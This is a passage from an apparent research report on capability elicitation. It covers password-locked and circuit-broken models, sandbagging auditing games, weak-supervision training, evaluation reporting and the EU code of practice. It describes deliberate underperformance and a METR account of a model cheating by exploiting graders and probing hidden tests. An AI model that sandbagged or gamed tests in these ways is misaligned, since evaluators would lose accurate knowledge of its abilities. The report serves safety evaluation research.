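Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the skill harder to recover with circuit-breaking. This is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the password is absent. They compared fine-tuning with three methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged:

- Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples in the prompt.
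- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.
- Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, the prompting methods recovered the hidden skill from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

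A later test of the same two kinds of lock gave less consistent results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, applied several methods to locked Mistral models. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Instruct" models are base models trained further to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
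|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| The researchers' own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the password-locked models. The number of demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues were interested in training with few demonstrations, and compare results with four and sixteen elsewhere in the study, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied between repeats. Five fine-tuning runs on the password-locked base model averaged 28.2%, with a reported variation of 17 points either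 way, so an evaluator who did only one run could have reached a very different conclusion.

The best method also varied among models that had only been prompted with a reason to answer badly. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73%, more than fine-tuning did, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-24B's score to 68%.

The researchers' own method sorts the model's attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) into groups whose activity tends to vary together. It then picks the heads that lose the most links to the rest of their group when the model underperforms, and trains small adjustments to those heads alone. The method did not need the password, and its results varied less between runs than those of full fine-tuning in nearly every comparison.

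Tan and colleagues restored hidden skills without retraining, by editing the model's internal state at a single layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on models with simpler locks, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed on circuit-broken models. To calculate the edit, they compared the model's internal state on 40 questions with the lock on and off. They therefore had to know how to switch the lock off, which an evaluator who suspected a hidden skill would not usually know.

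### Searching for models that underperform deliberately

In all these experiments, the elicitors knew that the model was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) for itself. A "red team" prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, had password locks, and the other three were harmless but might have distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

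The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompts raised the scores of some harmless models more than they raised Cedar's, and even text unrelated to the task sometimes raised scores.

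For the next phase, the blue team had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained each model on a single correct demonstration written by a stronger Claude model. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden performance, which the earlier prompting had failed to do. Oak underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, which requires tool use. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points.

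The training generally had to match the test. Demonstrations from other tasks helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak on InterCode-CTF. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden capability, although it had worked in some earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

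Adding noise to the parameters was unreliable too. On tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 on tasks where they performed normally. For models that were only told to underperform, the ratio was typically about two. A method that works on models told to underperform may therefore fail on models trained to do so.

For some tasks, evaluators may be unable to produce even one correct demonstration. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) tested training with a supervisor weaker than the model on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing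 dumb during safety evaluations*. Training the model to imitate the supervisor disrupted its pattern of wrong answers, so it produced some correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

Neither step was reliable alone, according to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The combination also depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from later use, because a model that could tell them apart could perform well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards.

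### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also give a model a skill it did not have. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the capability itself. The prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but may not include a French-English dictionary. A password that contains no information about the task meets this condition, so a good score with the password shows that the model had the skill before elicitation began.

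The small number of demonstrations also makes teaching an unlikely explanation. An answer to a four-option question conveys at most two bits of information, so 300 MMLU answers convey at most 600. Even with the text of the questions, that is far too little to teach the facts needed for thousands of questions in other subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues scored the models on problems outside the training set, so memorising the demonstrations would not have been enough.

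As a control, they also trained locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although these answers could hardly have taught the hidden skill. Almost any further training may therefore weaken a lock slightly. The effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, and was strongest only after four times as much training.

In the auditing game, it was harder to tell whether a method revealed a capability or taught it. The password raised Oak's score on InterCode-CTF by 13 points and one demonstration raised it by about 35, so R is about 2.7. The score with the password was therefore not the highest the model could reach. The demonstration's extra 22 points could reflect ordinary under-elicitation that the password did not fix, or something the demonstration taught. Selection may also have added to them, because the blue team trained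 for many rounds and kept the version with the best score on the test itself.

Models without a lock improved too. An unmodified Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one demonstration from that set, and gained the same after training on a demonstration of a programming task. Since the programming example could not have taught it the answers, the training probably improved how it approached questions in general. In tic-tac-toe, the training clearly taught models how to win. Most reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

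Quick improvement during fine-tuning also suggests that a model already had some of the relevant knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match medical terms with their identification codes. The model finished learning the pairs it already partly knew within 10 passes through the data, but was still learning pairs it had shown no sign of knowing up to the twentieth. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions that researchers could use to measure the difference between teaching a model a capability and eliciting one it already has.

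### Applying the results to ordinary models

A password lock may be easier to undo than an ordinary elicitation failure, because the researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model. A skill that nobody has yet learned to elicit may need more than one demonstration. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging could also be harder to remove than a password lock, because a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist the training.

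Greenblatt and colleagues tested the concern that a lock added late in training might be unusually easy to remove. They trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, locking some from the beginning of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small. It is uncertain whether this holds for large models.

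Ordinary failures can also be easier to fix than deliberately induced ones. One added sentence sharply raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Project Zero's tests, whereas no prompt recovered the circuit-broken model's programming skill. Password tests also measure only the recovery of skills that a prompt could bring out, so they give little information about what a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold.

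Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and train further, OpenAI needed to estimate how much a determined outsider could get from it. Like most models, it had no password that would reveal this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology and security tests. Whether this training revealed skills or taught them mattered less here, since an attacker could benefit either way.

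Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests but hardly at all on the security tests. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained below o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model at the time, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped much in security, because the original model never refused and web searches rarely found anything useful. More attempts at each security task raised the chance of at least one success, but a high success rate on the hardest challenges would have required hundreds of attempts.

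OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that a more elaborate scaffold might have raised scores further. Many of the failures on security tasks were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Other teams have sometimes reduced such failures by changing the scaffold. The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

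## How published evaluations report their set-up, and what written guidance asks for

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, examines how often academic papers describe their evaluations in enough detail for another team to repeat them. The researchers searched a bibliographic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 they found, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, programming or education. The researchers compared the tested models with the best ones available at the time and recorded which settings the papers disclosed.

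### Old models and missing settings

To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The researchers calculated each paper's gap as

gap = ECI of the best public model when the tests ran − ECI of the best model the paper tested.

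The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. But only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text could be checked stated when the tests ran. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption. Assuming a delay of a year reduced the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84.

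Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because teams often run their tests about a year before publication, when the best available models are weaker. Papers that state a date may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of programming papers. The audit is therefore good evidence that academic papers tend to test models weaker than the best available, but it gives only a rough idea of how much weaker.

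The ECI figures in *Frontier Lag* mainly reflect which model a team tested, not how skilfully the team tested it, although the paper calls the shortfall a "publication elicitation gap". Two teams that tested the same model on the same day would have the same gap, even if one typed in each question once and the other spent months on a scaffold. A team that tested the best available model with a poor prompt would have a gap of zero.

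The audit's evidence about elicitation comes from what the papers disclosed. This table gives the share of full-text papers that reported each item, counting only papers to which that item applied.

| Item | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

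Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every applicable setting, and none of the 705 education papers did. The overall share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

Even the figure for prompts may overstate how many tests others could repeat, because a paper can disclose its strategy as "zero-shot" (a prompt without solved examples) without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

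The figure for tools may exaggerate the problem. Some researchers who tested a plain chatbot may not have thought to mention that it had no tools, and others may have published their settings with their code. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and they used an AI model to extract the details. They could not tell whether the missing information would have changed any result. Still, 1.18% is so low that even large errors would leave most papers without enough detail for a second team to copy the set-up.

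An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, although each study had tested only particular models in a particular set-up.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrated how several weaknesses might combine. They applied nine downgrades to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, reducing it to 9.9%. This drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because only three of the nine steps used direct comparisons on that benchmark, and all three also switched to an older model. The estimate for removing tools came from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, so it does not isolate the effect of tools.

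As a remedy, they propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They suggest adding seven of its fields to existing guidelines: the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning mode, tool access, the scaffold, the prompting strategy and the sampling settings. These details would help a second team copy a finished set-up, but would not show how long the first team worked on it or how many alternatives it tried.

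### Improving a set-up without fooling oneself

Trying many alternatives and reporting the best result can raise a score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results are independent, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of the 20 will average about 63%. In practice, the inflation would probably be smaller because the prompts would tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Running the best-scoring prompt on held-out tasks removes the inflation because those tasks weren't used to choose it.

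NAAIMES describes tuning a set-up on the data used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the items for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

With a benchmark of 100 questions, this could leave 25 for the final score. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, too wide to detect most of the elicitation gaps in this report. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items usually matters more than the share. The guidance covers automatically graded tests such as question answering. It does not cover tests of agents, although NAAIMES considers many of the same practices useful for them.

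METR's 2024 guidelines are meant mainly for agents. They aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Train the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on a development suite, a set of tasks for improving the set-up. Read the failed runs and fix the most important causes.
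3. Stop once the easily fixable failures are gone and the team has dealt with every major type of failure. The team may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the model on held-out tasks. Correct any remaining failures that have an easy, general fix, and leave those that seem to reflect a real limit.

Some fixes might help on one kind of task and hurt on another. The team can try to make these fixes on the development suite and accept whatever failures remain, or decide in advance to correct such failures in the final test too.

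Correcting failures in the final test depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 held-out tasks. One reviewer thinks 10 of the 60 failures have an easy fix, and another thinks 25 do. METR allows evaluators to count such runs as successes, which would give a score of 50% or 65% from the same transcripts. Evaluators can also fix the problem and run the task again. If half of the repeated runs succeeded, the scores would be 45% and 52.5%. Rerunning tasks takes more time and compute but reduces the influence of the reviewers' opinions, because the model still has to solve the task.

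The corrections also weaken the protection held-out tasks provide, because the evaluator changes the result after seeing the failures. METR limits this risk by counting a fix as easy only if it would work for nearly any task. It also suggests that a third party read the transcripts and check that every run counted as a failure has an explanation.

Other checks can show that a score is too high or too low. A much higher score on the development suite than on the held-out tasks may indicate overfitting. Frequent failures on easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone has manipulated the evaluation, because a developer might want a dangerous model to look weak.

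According to METR's *Resources*, a small team experienced in such evaluations could hopefully complete this work within a month. METR acknowledges that the result may still be too low if the team misses an easily fixable limitation, or too high if it mistakes a real limitation for an easily fixable one.

The AI Security Institute's protocol resembles a checklist for running an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. They also guard against information leaking from the test tasks into the development work. To raise the score, they fix gross failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

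The protocol also asks researchers to report changes that did not help. This should save colleagues from repeating failed ideas and give them a fairer view of which techniques work. But the institute presents this reporting as a way to share knowledge internally, so it does not correct the bias towards large gains in published re-runs. NAAIMES asks for a similar record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings the team discarded. An outside reader could learn from such a log how much a team had tried, which they could not learn from the final score alone.

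The AI Security Institute says that current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It describes elicitation as partly a craft, with evolving norms for the more intuitive and creative parts of the work, and has set up a working group to coordinate those norms.

### Elicitation under the EU code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets expectations for evaluators' skill and resources. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page about the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The elicitation requirements are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

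The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Companies must use techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match two things:

- what the relevant misuse actors could achieve;
- how people are likely to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools.

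When companies determine a model's expected use, they have to consider products already built on similar models if they know about them and cannot rule out that their own model will be used in a similar way. Under this rule, a company that knew of a specialised security platform such as XBOW's might have to test its new model with equivalent scaffolding. It could not justify a simple scaffold just by having always used one.

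The requirement to match misuse actors is harder to apply, because the company has to estimate how skilled and patient those people are. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant work, beyond accepted best practice, so a set-up that qualifies this year may not qualify next year.

The code is more specific about the evaluation team, whose members should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, development of a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The team also needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, close to METR's estimate of a month.

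These are minimum conditions for good elicitation, and meeting them does not prove that a team is good at it. In Palisade's contest, the hours spent on an agent had no clear link to its results. Twenty working days may also be much less than a serious attacker would spend. The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If a company expected a similar group to misuse its model, the requirement to match misuse actors could call for far more than 20 days of elicitation.

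Each company has to explain to the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model, how it scored the tests, and what access and resources the evaluators had. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but not to catch most faults reliably. A bug that affected a fifth of the runs would be missing from all five samples about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

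The European Commission's code requires companies to publish only a summary of this report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details from the summary. A company can demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its evaluation code and elicitation techniques, so a regulator might be able to repeat a test that outside researchers could not.

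### Disclosure in two system cards

Outside researchers mostly have to rely on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. The table shows its findings for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. "Weapons-related tests" means tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

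| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and attempts | Flexible token limits in security tests; pass@5 on long virology questions | Pass@12 in security tests; several runs per task in tests of AI self-improvement |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a security test called CyberGym | Applied where relevant, without naming the tests |
| Tools | Code editor and terminal in security tests; tools and agent harnesses in weapons-related tests | Reported for security tests |
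| Prompts | Revised after studying failures in weapons-related tests | Applied where relevant, without naming the tests |
| Version trained not to refuse | Used in weapons-related tests | Used where relevant, without naming the tests |

According to this comparison, Anthropic linked its techniques to particular tests more often than OpenAI did, which helps readers judge which scores might be too low because of weak elicitation. A second team could not tell where to set the limit from a description such as "flexible token limits", however. The team could copy the number of attempts OpenAI gave for its security tests, but would also need the scaffold. A plot of scores at different token budgets would be more useful than either description.

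The comparison lists no working hours or team sizes for either company, so it provides no measure of human effort. It is a brief summary and may omit details from the cards. Both models date from 2025, and newer cards may disclose more or less.

Google DeepMind disclosed some more specific budgets for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its AI research tests, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation from the other five developers, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

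### Whether a second team would get the same score

A second team with the exact code, prompts and settings of a finished set-up should get a similar score, apart from random variation. Access to these also lets outsiders check a method on new problems, as MathArena did with Huang and Yang's published code.

Evaluators who run identical code may still test a model under different conditions. NAAIMES warns that companies serving the same model may use different context lengths or less precise arithmetic, which can change what the model can do. It recommends recording the provider and comparing results on the exploratory items with published results. With two to five items, though, this check would reveal only a very large difference.

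A team that starts from the beginning and follows the written guidance has many more decisions to make:

| Part of the work | What the team can follow exactly | What the team has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the tasks | A published list of which tasks are in each set | How to divide a new set of tasks |
| Finding improvements | Keeping a log and testing against a baseline | Which prompts, tools and scaffolds to try |
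| Sorting failures | Explaining every failed run | Whether a failure has an easy, general fix |
| Deciding when to stop | A fixed number of days or tokens | Whether any useful ideas remain |
| Matching misuse actors | Using the resources specified for them | How skilled those actors would be |

In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the same AI builder, given the same instructions and tools, produced scaffolds of varying quality, which is some evidence that these judgements matter. Human teams also differ in experience, so their results might vary more. But they might also notice and correct mistakes that an automated builder would miss.

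None of the guidance reports a test in which separate teams followed it and compared their scores. METR had not completed a full evaluation using its own method when it published its guidelines. It suggested having another team try to beat the first team's score. This would show whether the first score was too low, but not whether two teams that independently followed the guidelines would get the same score.

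A smaller study could test the part of METR's method where two reviewers may disagree about which failures are easy to fix. Both would classify the same failed runs without seeing each other's answers. The researchers could then calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of runs on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

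In the earlier example, the reviewers marked 10 and 25 of the 60 failures as easy to fix. If eight failures were on both lists, the reviewers would agree on 41 of the 60, or 68%. Assigning the same numbers of labels at random would produce about 56% agreement, so kappa would be only about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A kappa this low would suggest that the guidelines need clearer definitions or more examples before two teams could be expected to correct the same failures.

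## What a single result can establish about a model

A score applies only to the set-up that produced it, however well evaluators document that set-up and classify its failures. How much they can learn about the model from the score depends on whether the model succeeded or failed.

### Why a success shows more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test machine within the rules, the evaluator knows it can do so with that set-up, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt shows only that the set-up used didn't work. Gwern (2020), an independent writer experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, tweeted, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

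An essay by Gwern gives examples from GPT-3. The model had scored below chance on a test of word meanings, and better prompts raised its score above 70%. In French-to-English translation, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one that only labelled each language, apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue. Gwern compares this with giving an IQ test to a child, who could easily fail it on purpose but would be unlikely to ace it by accident.

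The earlier notation S(m, T, e), for model, tasks and elicitation, makes the argument precise. Let E be the set of all set-ups that the evaluator considers legitimate, and define the model's capability as the best score that any of them would obtain:

C(m, T) = max S(m, T, e), over all e in E.

No set-up in E can score more than C, so every accurate score is a lower bound on C. A better set-up can raise the bound but never lower it. The argument fails if the measured score is higher than the true one, or if the set-up should not have been in E.

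### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024) say in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that most practitioners already use a definition much like this one. On that definition, a model is capable of a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that chooses every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would say that it can do chemistry.

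They think the definition is still too broad, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose somebody separates Ming vases from forgeries by picking out the worn ones. This works perfectly if the forgeries in the collection happen to be the worn ones, but it is not an ability to detect forgeries. Similarly, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the early language model BERT relied largely on simple rules, such as checking how many words the sentences shared. It did worse on examples designed to defeat those rules.

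Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They don't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output. To test this, they suggest checking that the output changes when the question changes in a relevant way and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer "58" if 24 replaces 23, and still "57" if "plus" replaces "+". A model told to always answer "57" would fail the first check.

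To apply this account, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. This fits the usual view of refusals, which is that safety training makes a model try harmful tasks less often but mostly leaves its success rate unchanged when it does try. A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. The definition might still credit that model with the capability, and Harding and Sharadin describe an amendment that would avoid this.

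The account draws on a distinction from linguistics and cognitive science. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains that competence is often defined as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as observable behaviour. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the distinction to ask when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a real difference from human abilities and when they are only superficial. Harding and Sharadin also take from Firestone the point that the same test conditions can hold back one model more than another.

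On these accounts, a model's capabilities don't depend on who is testing it, just as a vase expert doesn't lose the ability to spot forgeries by walking into a dark room. A skilled evaluator learns more about those capabilities without changing them.

It is hard to decide which parts of a set-up are conditions and which belong to the thing being tested. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts and sampling settings as conditions. They suggest treating a complex scaffold that chains many calls together as part of a new model. They also count a fine-tuned model as new, although fine-tuning that takes few resources gives indirect evidence about the original. They consider the boundary largely a matter of convention. Two evaluators could therefore accept both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, and still disagree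 about whether the higher one describes the model or the model plus its harness.

For practical decisions, the evaluator has to specify which set-ups are in E. If E includes prompts that contain the answer, every model scores perfectly. If E includes only the evaluator's own scaffold, the model's "capability" is the score the evaluator has already measured.

### Scores that are too high

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if all its successes are genuine. Oracle feedback can turn a series of guesses into a success that a user without that feedback could not repeat. Leaked answers can also inflate a score. Harding and Sharadin cite a study by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset used to test reasoning about cause and effect.

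Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of the tasks, always gets those right, and solves the others at a rate p. It will score c + (1 − c)p. If c is 20% and p is 50%, the model scores 60%, which is 10 points more than it would score on new tasks of the same kind. An evaluator who knew c could correct for this, but developers often keep their training data private.

Choosing the best of many set-ups can also inflate a score even if every success in it is genuine, as in the earlier example of 20 prompts. If n set-ups all have the same true success rate p, and their results on N tasks are independent, the expected best score is approximately

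p + cₙ √(p(1 − p)/N),

where cₙ is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 set-ups, cₙ is 1.87. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the square root is 5 percentage points, so the best score will average about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59%.

| Set-ups tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks | Expected best score, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 53% |
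| 20 | 59% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |

An ordinary margin of error does not correct for choosing the best of several set-ups. If 20 set-ups each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 100 tasks, there is a 44% chance that at least one will score 60% or more. The usual 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% runs from about 50.4% to 69.6%, which excludes the true rate. An evaluator who reports how many set-ups were tried can allow for the selection by subtracting more from the score. For a lower bound with 95% confidence, the subtraction is about 8 points for a single set-up and about 14 for the best of 20. Re-running the best set-up on held-out tasks is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.

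Selecting the best of 20 set-ups affects claims about success rates more than claims about single tasks. If any of the set-ups solved a particular task within the rules, the model can solve that task. The evaluator errs only in expecting the best set-up's 59% success rate to hold on other tasks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Rule-breaking was a much larger problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

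| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, so results on a few long tasks can change the estimate considerably. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the figures to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

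Only one of the three treatments, counting the cheating attempts as failures, could give a lower bound, because it gives the model no credit for tasks on which it cheated. The bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is a safer lower bound than the estimate of 11.3 hours. Even 5 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

Discarding runs that are not genuine attempts at the task is closest to what Harding and Sharadin recommend. If a model copied the expected answer from a file, removing the file would change the model's answer without changing the task, so the original run was not a genuine attempt. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Harding and Sharadin warn that results become less reliable as the number of genuine attempts falls.

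Counting the attempts as successes measures how often the model can get a grader to accept its work by any means. That could help in judging how secure the grader is, but it is weak evidence of how long a software task the model can complete.

METR trusts none of the three figures, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based the first judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

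METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A different evaluator might have elicited fewer cheating attempts from GPT-5.6 Sol and so produced a more precise estimate.

### When a low score supports an upper bound

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can't do, and a lower bound doesn't answer that. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation by this purpose. The evaluation should produce a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use similar techniques:

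- Human-bounding elicitation limits what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model.
- Generalisation-bounding elicitation limits how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in its real-world inputs unlocks behaviour that did not appear in the test.

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the adversary. If the red team is at least as capable as the adversary, its best result is an upper bound on what the adversary could achieve. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

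The bound is convincing only if the contractors outnumber the possible attackers and are also clearly better at the work or have more time and money. Suppose there are 100 contractors and 40 possible attackers, all equally skilled, and exactly one of the 140 would find a set-up that works. There is still a 40/140, or 29%, chance that this person is an attacker.

The comparison also assumes that the model and its environment stay the same. As researchers publish better scaffolds, both attackers and the red team can use them. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can respond when a new test reveals a danger. Once outsiders can download the model, though, the developer can't withdraw it, and no red team can find everything the research community might discover.

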